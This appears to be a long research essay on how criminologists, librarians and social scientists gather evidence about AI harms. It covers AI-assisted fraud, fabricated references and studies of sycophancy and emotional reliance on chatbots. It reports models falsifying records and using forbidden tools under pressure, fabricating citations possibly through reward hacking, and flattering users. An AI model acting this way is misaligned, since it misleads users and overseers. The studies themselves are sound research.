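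Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute wanted a taskforce in the National Crime Agency, which handles serious and organised crime, to collect data on criminal groups' use of AI. They also wanted police intelligence to shape tests of AI models. UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute calls for AI crime taskforce* reports that they urged the AI Security Institute to make fraud an immediate priority. Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency responds to AI crime warning* reports that the agency promised to "closely examine" the recommendations.

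Investigators may know of cases missing from the statistics, so their testimony is a good reason to look for more evidence. It is weaker evidence that criminal use of AI is accelerating, because officers who have learned to recognise AI will see more of it even if offenders' habits stay the same. The National Crime Agency (2026) found no evidence in fraud reports of a substantial change in the overall threat in 2025. This does not rule out acceleration, because offenders could replace older methods with AI without committing more fraud in total.

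A second approach is to read what offenders write to one another. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on criminology and a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found plenty of interest in AI but little disruption. AI mattered most where offenders had already automated their work, as with social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. Skilled offenders used it for routine programming, while beginners got little from coding assistants because they could already get ready-made scripts. Beginners also valued the company and identity that came with learning from other hackers, which a chatbot does not replace.

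These findings suggest a limit to the institute's test that testing more models could not have revealed. If beginners rarely lack instructions, a model that provides better ones may change little. However, both studies found that safeguards make a difference. The forums are also an incomplete record, because offenders can boast or keep their best methods private, and Hughes and colleagues did not study states or serious organised crime groups.

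Hughes and colleagues also criticise policymakers' attention to scenarios in which an AI escapes human control and hacks critical infrastructure. They argue that talk of these scenarios exaggerates the technology's power, attracts investors and encourages regulation that favours large companies. They may be right about who benefits, but the habits of petty cybercriminals are poor evidence about what an advanced model might do by itself.

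### Whom the AI Security Institute asked

The institute began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In early 2025 it became the AI Security Institute, with a national security remit that dropped bias, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). The change removed discrimination, the subject of the COMPAS dispute, from its official scope but kept fraud. By June it had a Criminal Misuse team studying fraud, social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or information) and radicalisation.

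Recruiters for the AI Security Institute's Criminal Misuse team mainly wanted computer scientists. Mai (2025), in *Research Scientist / Engineer opportunity in UK AISI's Criminal Misuse team*, asked for a strong background in machine learning or AI research. The institute's *Criminal Misuse Research Scientist* advert listed research experience in computer science, AI or a related field among the required skills. It did not mention criminology, although the institute welcomed research on criminal misuse and scams. Another advert, *Research Engineer*, for work on AI's effects on society, included criminology in a list of desirable specialisations. Adverts do not show whom the institute appointed, so it may employ criminologists, but it did not require training in criminology to study crime.

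Criminologists influenced the fraud test through their publications. Mai and colleagues based their six stages partly on studies in *Crime Science* and the *International Review of Victimology* that use crime scripts, which break an offence into the steps an offender must complete. Police and policy officials reviewed the stages, scenarios and prompts in workshops and helped write the grading rules. Mai and colleagues name no criminologist among the people they consulted. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* likewise credits national security partners and serious crime experts within government. The institute does not publish all its methods, so there may have been other advisers.

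Police officers were a sensible choice for checking whether a prompt resembled a real scam, since they have what Collins and Evans would call contributory expertise in investigating fraud. A criminologist is better trained to ask how the cases police see differ from the ones they don't, and what beginners lack. The answers to both questions affect what a low score on the test means.

### Campedelli's criminology of machines

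Criminologists may also be able to help when the offender is a machine. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, argues that criminologists should study groups of AI agents, meaning systems that act with some independence and influence one another. People might build such groups for crime, with one agent finding victims, another winning their trust and a third moving the money. Harm might also emerge from agents that nobody designed to cause it, as when pricing algorithms in Germany's petrol market learned to keep prices high together.

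Criminologists have long studied how people learn crime from one another. According to differential association theory, people are more likely to offend when their close associates mostly approve of breaking the law. Social learning theory adds rewards, punishments and imitation as influences. Campedelli suggests that AI agents might learn harmful behaviour from one another in a similar way, but faster and without guilt or empathy. Criminologists could test whether these theories hold for machines, run experiments on how one agent's traits affect a group, help build benchmarks, and apply what they know about preventing and policing crime.

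Campedelli complains that AI researchers call for help from other disciplines but almost never mention criminology. Campedelli's evidence includes a major report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues on the risks of interacting agents, which never uses the word "criminology" in nearly 100 pages. Like the counts of published papers, this shows that criminology is absent, not that AI researchers have rejected it. Campedelli also holds criminologists partly responsible, because they could submit work to AI conferences and teach their students about AI.

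The parts of the theory that Campedelli applies most directly to machines are not the best supported. A meta-analysis that Campedelli cites found strong evidence linking crime to people's associates, but weaker evidence for imitation and for rewards and punishments. In reply to sceptics who think that machines will simply copy us, Campedelli expects machines to become less like humans as companies train them on machine-generated text. But that change would also make a century of research on human offenders less useful for predicting what machines will do. Campedelli accepts that the theories may need replacing. This problem weakens the case for criminologists' theories more than the case for their experience with experiments and institutions.

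Campedelli expects other sceptics to doubt that AI agents are autonomous enough to matter, or to think that criminologists have more urgent work. No AI safety researcher seems to have published a direct reply, but some AI researchers have borrowed from criminology. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the fraud diamond, which explains fraud by pressure, opportunity, rationalization and capability. They added the capable guardian, someone able to prevent a crime, from routine activity theory. They varied these conditions for seven models working alone, so their experiment does not test Campedelli's ideas about groups.

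In one task, models had to complete a record truthfully, such as a tax report. Adding an internal reporting line that conflicted with the facts, which counted as rationalization, raised the average share of distorted records from 1.2% to 24.8%. In another task, models used a forbidden tool more often when the permitted one had failed permanently than when it was temporarily unavailable. This held in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario. Raising the stakes had no consistent effect.

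The borrowed terms may have changed meaning. In criminology, a rationalization is an account that makes an act seem acceptable to the offender. Qi and colleagues also apply the word to an explicit instruction to answer questions wrongly, on the grounds that the instruction appeals to a higher duty to prevent harm. A model that complies may only be following the instruction. Qi and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour and make none about motives, but the finding that "rationalization" matters more than pressure could mislead a reader who takes the word in its usual sense.

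### Warnings and attacks in late 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also acted without waiting for crime data. On 3 November its chief executive warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Officials pointed to the number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing with AI. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

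Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploited were not new. If the later report is right, the rise began before the November warning, though the two statements may concern different kinds of attack. The phrase "a marked rise" also doesn't quantify the increase, and organisations' reports to the agency have the same problems of detection and attribution as reports to the police.

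The attacks fit Hughes and colleagues' view that AI intensifies familiar crime, but the finding of little technical disruption that they published in March may already be out of date. The institute's fraud test would not have predicted the attacks, because it graded written answers and the attackers used agents. The institute had named agents as a concern in 2025 and was recruiting people to test them.

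The people responsible for AI safety in government therefore acted on capability first, but they also used crime data. Mai and colleagues chose their three frauds using figures on how common and costly each one was. Whether harm must be documented before anyone restricts a technology is a harder question, but running a test restricts nobody, and waiting for Maras's harmonised statistics would have taken years. Testing capability first was reasonable as long as testers keep checking their results against actual cases. For that, investigators would need to record which model an offender used, for which step of the crime, and how much the victim lost. Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely identify even the model.

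## Librarians' reports of fabricated references and biased search

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, readers began asking reference librarians for books and articles that a chatbot had made up. These fabrications are easier to verify than AI-assisted fraud, because anyone with a good catalogue can check whether a book exists, whereas victims of fraud often cannot tell whether AI was involved. The evidence grew from anecdotes to large counts in about three years, and machine learning researchers eventually found fabricated references in their own papers. Library and information scholars have also criticised how search engines portray people, and the plan to replace search results with generated answers. Those claims are harder to check, because the system may be working as its designers intended.

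### From anecdotes to counts

According to 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books*, the reference librarian Eddie Kristan had been getting requests for invented books since GPT-3.5 came out. In January 2023, *The Efficacy of ChatGPT* (Kendrick, 2023) reported that the references ChatGPT supplied did not lead to any sources. 8bitlibrarian's *When Chat GPT Falters* describes a student who could not find an article in the journal that was supposed to contain it, then said ChatGPT had suggested it. These cases showed that the problem existed but not how common it was.

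*Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (Walters and Wilder, 2023) measures how often ChatGPT's references are fabricated or contain errors. Walters works at a college library and Wilder is a sociologist. In April 2023 they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each to write a short literature review, with at least five scholarly sources, on each of 42 topics typical of first-year university courses, such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit. They looked for all 636 references in library catalogues, databases and publishers' websites. If the title and authors nearly matched a real work, they counted the reference as real, even if it gave the wrong journal or year. Before counting an article as fabricated, they browsed the journal issue where it should have been.

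GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. Both invented 70% of the book chapters they cited, though there were only 33 chapters in all. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error such as a wrong date or page number.

Walters and Wilder also suggested that developers make language models handle references differently from other text. Models paraphrase freely, which does little harm in ordinary prose, but readers use titles as search terms. If a model replaces one word of a title with a synonym, even a better one, readers may no longer find the work.

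### Rates in newer models

*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the chatbot made up 195 of 2,736 references, or 7%, when asked about orthopaedic clinical guidelines. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail. In a similar earlier study, GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, made up 7.9%. The two studies used different prompts and guidelines, so comparing them cannot show whether the newer model makes up fewer references.

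Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, without letting them search the web, for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, and checked the 69,557 references they produced against three databases.

| Model | References given | Share classed as fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% |
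| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,105 | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 7,976 | 48.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8,952 | 49.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% |

OpenAI's small model improved greatly from one generation to the next, while Anthropic's got worse. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for foundational work, which has had more time to spread through their training data.

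These percentages are probably too high. Naser's headline rates appear to count a reference as fabricated unless it closely matched a database record. When another model searched the web, it found that 71 of 75 looser matches were genuine, as were 8 of 75 references with no adequate match. Most of the ten models are also small or old, so the table is a poor guide to how often subscribers to a leading chatbot get fabricated references in late 2026.

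*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that fabricated references persist even though leading chatbots can now search the web. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared models from three Chinese developers and found that, without internet access, those released in 2026 cite far more than their 2025 predecessors and give more fake references per answer. The paper suggests, but did not test, that developers rewarded the models during training for citing sources they had looked up, and that the models keep citing when they can't look anything up.

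### The burden on libraries and archives

A model's error rate doesn't measure the work of people who go looking for sources it fabricated. *Important notice*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warns the many researchers who use its archives that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even whole platforms. It adds that failing to find a document doesn't mean the ICRC is withholding it. As the notice implies, an invented file can make an honest archive look as if it is hiding something, a harm that an AI laboratory would be unlikely to think of. The notice doesn't give the number of requests the archives receive for invented documents.

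The notice is less reliable about the technology. It states that chatbots always produce an answer and cannot indicate that no information exists. But models sometimes decline to answer, and one of the GPT-3.5 essays that Walters and Wilder collected included a note that its references were only samples. The archivists know their collections better than they know how chatbots produce false references, much as the Cumbrian sheep farmers knew their land better than the source of its contamination.

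*AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* (Vergano, December 2025) reported an estimate by the Library of Virginia that ChatGPT had generated 15% of the reference questions it received by email. The estimate is weak evidence of how common such questions are. It covers one library's email and comes with no count or method, and staff may have little besides a question's style to tell them whether a chatbot wrote it. It also doesn't measure the rate of fabrication, since only some of those questions contained made-up references.

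The same staff are much more reliable about what the work involves. Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's services to researchers, told Vergano that it is much harder to prove that a unique record doesn't exist. An article has a journal, a volume and page numbers, so a librarian can open the volume and look. A letter or a court file may exist in a single copy, perhaps in a box that nobody has fully catalogued. Emilia Marcyk of Michigan State University similarly says in WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) that it is possible to show that an article isn't where it ought to be, but not to prove that it doesn't exist. Before ChatGPT, Marcyk could be fairly sure that any reference a reader brought in existed somewhere.

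Falls expected the library to ask researchers to check their sources and disclose any that came from AI, and probably to limit the time staff spend on verification. Such a limit would also affect people with genuine but obscure requests, including those who have never used a chatbot.

A columnist for Information Today had expected the requests to fall as people learned about the problem, but wrote in 2026, "I was wrong." Libraries could measure the rate instead of relying on such impressions by recording every request for a month and what staff found when they searched. Williams (2025) invited academic library staff who handle loans and reference questions to take part in a study of fabricated articles. The study could reach many more libraries than journalists have, but answers about past experience depend on memory. The reports have received some attention outside libraries. The AI Incident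 Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, includes WKAR's story.

### Fabricated references in machine learning's own papers

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted for the 2025 NeurIPS conference and listed 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 66 of the references as complete inventions, including an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe", and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. About a third of the references carried an identifier belonging to a different, real paper, so a reviewer who checked only that the link worked would have missed the error. Ansari counted this as the main fault in only four references.

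Ansari writes of "deception", but the data don't show that any author meant to deceive. One of the references had already appeared in an early version of somebody else's paper, so a model or an author may have copied an existing mistake. Ansari also worked alone from GPTZero's list, so the study is not an independent check on the company. GPTZero stands to gain from alarm about fabricated references. Its chief executive told Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, that another conference, ICLR, had hired the company to screen submissions. Readers can still check GPTZero's claims for themselves, as they can with ProPublica's COMPAS data, because the company published the references.

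Researchers without a product to sell have found the same thing. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 20 of 7,236 (0.3%) in 2024 to 275 of 10,606 (2.6%) in 2025. The researchers checked only references that seemed to cite work in computational linguistics or on the preprint server arXiv, so the true numbers are probably higher.

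Their method also shows why software alone cannot do this job. The software flagged 2,950 papers, but when the researchers checked these by hand, they found fabricated references in only 295. About 5% of the papers with one flagged reference contained a fabricated one, compared with 61% of those with four. Fabricated references are rare among hundreds of thousands of real ones, so even a low rate of false alarms produces more wrong flags than correct ones. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) found another source of false alarms. Of 828 suspicious references in computing education papers, 229 were correct in the paper and wrong only in the publisher's database. They still confirmed 17 fabricated references at one conference in 2026, up from three the year before.

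The problem extends well beyond computing. *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) describes an analysis by *Nature* and Grounded AI of about 4,000 publications from 2025. Reporters checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and found that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. If the same share of all publications that year were affected, 65 in about 4,000, the total would be more than 110,000 out of seven million. This rough estimate may well be low, because the reporters did not check several hundred less suspicious publications and the sample covered only large publishers. Librarians also find such papers. Retraction Watch reported that a librarian named Waite had searched for all 14 references in a Springer Nature medical article and found that 12 did not exist.

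None of these figures is directly comparable with Walters and Wilder's 55%. Walters and Wilder counted references, while the later studies mostly count papers with at least one bad reference. The definitions also differ. GPTZero flags a reference to a real paper if it adds authors who don't exist, whereas Walters and Wilder treated minor mistakes about authors as errors in a reference to a real work.

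### What conferences and laboratories did

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that a paper with incorrect references was "not necessarily invalidated", since an author might have used a language model only to format them. That is true of any one paper, but it doesn't settle what a fabricated reference implies about the care taken with the rest. Jessica (2026) raised this question in *machine learning research is not serious research*, on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, and also asked whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them.

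Other organisers were stricter. ICLR (2026) ran an automated check on its submissions, had at least three people examine every flagged paper, and rejected all those with confirmed fabrications, subject to appeal. The organisers told Naddaf and Quill that the check had flagged about 1,000 manuscripts but would not say how many they rejected. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. Sakai and colleagues had argued against immediate penalties because authors may unknowingly copy a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager. ACL holds that authors must still confirm for themselves that every source exists. In May 2026 arXiv went further and announced a one-year ban for authors who leave clear evidence, such as fabricated references, that they did not check a model's output. Tay, a librarian in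 Singapore, explained the new rule to researchers because arXiv's computer science chair had announced it in a thread on X rather than on the site.

Neither ICLR nor ACL mentions librarians in its account of the checks. Both searched databases and then had people look for any references that were missing, much as Walters and Wilder had done in 2023, but anyone might arrive at such an obvious procedure independently. They also had less need of librarians' testimony because they could find the fabrications in their own submissions. In 2024 only about one computational linguistics paper in 360 was affected, so organisers had little to act on, and the delay of about three years is not good evidence that they ignored the warnings.

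Researchers who measure fabrication do cite the library study. Naser dates empirical work on the subject from Walters and Wilder. This gives them slightly too much credit, because their own paper lists six earlier studies (five in medicine) in which 51% of 732 references were fabricated.

Laboratories have mostly responded by connecting chatbots to web search and by studying why models guess. Adam Kalai and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that standard training and tests reward a confident guess over an admission of ignorance. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) discusses a related idea from alignment research, reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. A rater who doesn't check references will like a fabricated one as much as a real one, so training on such ratings could teach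 a model to fabricate them.

Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, taken from different stages of training. Some questions had well-known sources, some had obscure ones and some had none. The fabrication rate was 4.8% in the base models, which have only learned to predict text, and 56.7% after the further training that turns them into assistants. Explicitly asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in the trained models, but not in the base models. This fits reward hacking, in which models learn to fabricate because training rewards it, but the trained models may simply have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi had also predicted that training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it did not. The paper concludes that reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven"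 the cause. The cause matters to developers, because better search might not stop fabrication if training rewards it. It makes no difference to a librarian looking for a fabricated book, and the study did not measure the time librarians lose this way.

### Noble's searches

Everyone, including the developer, would call a fabricated reference a mistake. In *Algorithms of Oppression* (2018), Safiya Noble, who trained in library and information science, described a harm that occurred without any malfunction. When she searched Google for "black girls" in 2011, pornography ranked at the top of the results. Noble argued that Google, which makes its money from advertising, presented its rankings as neutral information while letting commercial interests decide how Black women and girls appeared to everyone who searched. The book adds other searches, news events and a history of bias in classification.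 It also criticizes librarians, who had argued for decades about prejudiced subject headings in their own catalogues.

This evidence has limits. Noble's searches were not a random sample, and nobody can rerun a Google search from 2011. Google had changed the results for that phrase well before the book came out. A ranking may also reflect what people publish and click on more than any engineer's decision. Still, a screenshot is enough to show that a result occurred, and the later change shows that Google could do something about it. A systematic audit could show how often such results appeared and whether searches for other groups fared better, which screenshots cannot. Noble's central claim is that a company should answer for harmful results even when its ranking works as designed. No audit would settle that, because it depends on what one thinks companies owe the public.

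Some criticism of the book was careless. Inside Higher Ed reported in February 2018 that a historian at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had used an IEEE Twitter account to criticise the book because someone had tried searches described in its publicity and got different results. The historian had not read the book, and apologised. Wanting to replicate a result is reasonable, but a reader of the book would have known that its best-known search was several years old. The incident shows that people can judge a work's credibility before looking at its evidence. It is weak evidence about engineers in general, because the critic was a historian posting on social media.

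### Shah and Bender on generated answers

In 2021 Donald Metzler and other researchers at Google proposed replacing search engines' ranked lists of documents with a language model that would answer questions as a human expert might. Chirag Shah, an information scientist, and Emily Bender, a computational linguist, objected in *Situating Search* (2022). Both had technical training and published the paper at a computing conference, so they were part of the field even though they were outside the Google project.

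Metzler's group had admitted that language models were prone to hallucinate and could not justify their answers by pointing to documents, but treated these as problems to solve. Shah and Bender doubted that solving them would be enough, because even an accurate answer may leave the reader worse off. Drawing on earlier research into how people look for information, they argued that searchers often start without a clear question. They browse, pick up the vocabulary, compare sources and find out that authorities disagree. In Shah and Bender's view, a single fluent answer gives searchers much less chance to do this, and can make it harder to see where a statement came from and whether to trust it.

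The paper's argument is conceptual, and it did not compare people using the two kinds of system. For many questions, such as when a pharmacy closes, browsing has no value. People who get a list of links may just click the first one. Microsoft and Google began offering generated answers in 2023, and these now usually come with links, which partly meets the objection. But commercial rivalry would have pushed both companies to offer generated answers whether or not the argument was right, so their decision does not refute it.

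Links help only readers who follow them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verify references that AI gives them, yet 42% copied reference entries without checking, and 77% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Other readers are unlikely to be more careful with a chatbot's sources than researchers are with the sources in their own work. Marcyk has noticed that some people now come to the library to verify an answer they already have. This fits Shah and Bender's account of how generated answers change the way people search, although the two critics would want people to check answers like this. Librarians cannot count the people who never check, because those people do not come to the reference desk. An experiment could include them by having people research an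 unfamiliar subject with either links or generated answers, then testing what they understood and whether they knew that the sources disagreed.

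## Experiments and interviews by social scientists

AI safety researchers were asking for experiments on people before most of the public had used a chatbot. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, wrote that a background in machine learning was not enough for some of the work the field needed. Researchers have since run large trials of how chatbots affect their users, studied users and data workers through fieldwork, and applied measurement theory from the social sciences to tests of language models, though little of this is what Irving and Askell had in mind.

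### What the 2019 invitation asked for

One way to align an AI system is to ask people many questions about which actions are better and train the system on their answers. This goes wrong if people answer badly. Irving and Askell were interested in a remedy called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. Debate works only if honesty is the winning strategy, but a prejudiced judge might reward whichever debater appeals to the prejudice.

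AI systems could not yet hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the two debaters and the judge. In their prototype, both debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one of them lied about it to a judge who could not see it. At the end, each debater could reveal one pixel. The honest debater usually won. In an informal debate about theoretical computer science, however, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater did not realise what had gone wrong. Irving and Askell wanted people who knew how to design such experiments, and OpenAI advertised full-time jobs for them.

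Irving and Askell respected social scientists' expertise and did not require them to know any machine learning, but had already chosen the question they would study, which was whether humans can supervise AI. They cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's finding that commercial software failed to recognise the gender of Black women up to 34% of the time, and use it to illustrate how hard it is to write down rules about human values. They also describe an experiment in which employers treated otherwise identical CVs differently depending on whether the name sounded white or African American, and suggest repeating it with debates to see whether judges become less biased. They say that biased training data is already an alignment problem, but they were not recruiting sociologists to provide evidence that AI was hurting people.

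Companies later used other social science methods for a similar purpose. The McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* describes a workshop at Stanford where Google DeepMind researchers presented rules for model behaviour drawn from focus groups in marginalised American communities. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic presented a set of principles crowdsourced online, which did modestly better on tests of bias than principles written by researchers. The people consulted in these projects had more say than a debate judge, because they helped decide what good behaviour is. But the companies were collecting preferences about how a model should behave, not evidence of what it has done to people.

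### Experiments on flattery

Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. AI safety researchers had been measuring it for several years, mostly by checking whether a model agrees with a false statement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied instead whether models approve of what users have done and how this approval affects them. The team combined computer science, psychology and human-computer interaction. It released two experiments as a preprint in October 2025 and added a third for the version published in *Science* in March 2026.

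In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They endorsed 47% of the deceitful, illegal or otherwise harmful actions in a second set. On ordinary requests for advice, they endorsed the user's action 48% more than people did. The headline result, that models affirm users "49% more often than humans", looks like the average of these three figures. If so, it is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The Reddit figure is high partly because the team picked only posts that the community had condemned, which set the human rate at zero. The rates also exclude replies that did not explicitly take a side, and on ordinary requests for advice the typical model took a side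 in only 885 of 3,027 replies.

The experiments on people are stronger evidence of harm. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed these ratings compared with the disapproving ones.

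| Experiment | Participants | Being in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither a friendly tone nor telling people that an AI had written the reply made a significant difference to these two outcomes. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic setting, where willingness to repair fell by about 10%. Most outcomes were intentions that people stated immediately afterwards. But Cheng and colleagues also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, and found that 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

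The main weakness is that no group received a neutral reply, so the difference may come partly from flattery making people stubborn and partly from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues say they left out "neutral" replies because readers often took them as approval, which is a fair reason but doesn't solve the problem. Nobody in the live chats heard the other person's side either, and some of the participants who came away more certain may have been right.

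Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and four colleagues found a related effect on political opinion. Their September 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, and raised their opinion of their own intelligence and empathy. Participants enjoyed these chatbots because they felt validated, but their views became more extreme and certain because the chatbots gave them one-sided facts. Removing the compliments but keeping the one-sided facts might therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without making it less polarising.

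Participants also thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased. In Cheng's live chats, they rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. People tend to prefer answers that flatter them, at least when the subject is their own behaviour. Companies train models partly on ratings like these, so the experiments are directly relevant to the question Irving and Askell had asked about human judges.

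Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues later ran a longer study, *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, with 3,075 people across five experiments, one of which lasted three weeks. They report that sycophantic AI changed how people approached their closest relationships. Cheng and Lee are among the co-authors, so this is not a fully independent replication.

### Experiments on emotional reliance

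Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Seven authors were at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI.

People who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The coefficients, which seem to be per minute of daily use, are 0.03 on a four-point scale of loneliness and 0.10 on a five-point scale of dependence. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The study also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes they saw across all participants.

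The study randomly assigned people to voice or text, and this comparison gave the opposite result. People who heard the engaging voice were slightly less dependent than those who used text, by 0.11 points. However, the analysis holds time spent constant, and the engaging voice increased that time from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day. If talking for longer makes people dependent, the analysis leaves out some of the harm the voice caused. Comparing the groups without adjusting for time would better show what happens when a company introduces such a voice.

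Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomised the chatbot's behaviour in finer steps. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. With it they made five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, confided and claimed to have feelings. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

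The warm versions were initially 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but this advantage had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People with a warm version nevertheless grew more attached. Averaged over the month, they were 6 points sadder than people with a cold version when conversations ended, and this difference grew with time. By the end, they were also about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, one additional person came to want the AI more while liking it less. A moderately warm model had the strongest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were near that level of warmth.

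Warmth made no measurable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out an average effect much larger than a tenth of a standard deviation over one month. The trial therefore found attachment without a benefit, but no evidence that the attachment did harm. Kirk and colleagues suggest that time with a chatbot may displace healthier activities, which is plausible, but they did not establish it. An average for the general population can also hide serious harm to a few people, including the users whose delusions a chatbot has reportedly encouraged.

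### What people can explain about their own experience

Experimenters can measure only what they think to ask about. Before either of these trials, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues had analysed 582 posts about mental health from a Reddit forum for users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some users believed that Replika had needs and emotions of its own and felt obliged to look after it, a kind of dependence that a questionnaire about smartphone addiction would miss. Fang and colleagues cite this finding, but their dependence scale measures distress at separation and the feeling of needing the chatbot, so someone who stays with a chatbot out of duty might get a low score.

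Fieldwork can also uncover causes inside an organisation. Milagros Miceli, Martin Schuessler and Tianling Yang spent several weeks at two companies whose staff label images for machine learning. They found that clients and managers set the categories, and that annotators largely took them for granted. Researchers had usually blamed biased labels on the annotators' own prejudices. The finding matters to alignment researchers who train models on human judgements, because an annotator's answer may record what the client wanted.

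If a researcher carefully interviews ten people who say that a companion chatbot harmed them, each can describe what the chatbot said, what they believed at the time, what they did next and why they did not stop. The researcher can ask about other explanations, compare the accounts and check them against chat logs. If several people independently describe the same unusual sequence, such as staying up at night to comfort a chatbot that seemed distressed, that is good evidence that the sequence occurs and a reason to look for what in the product causes it. The interviews are weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the harm, because people can be wrong about why they feel as they do. For example, someone who became lonelier while using a chatbot may not know whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

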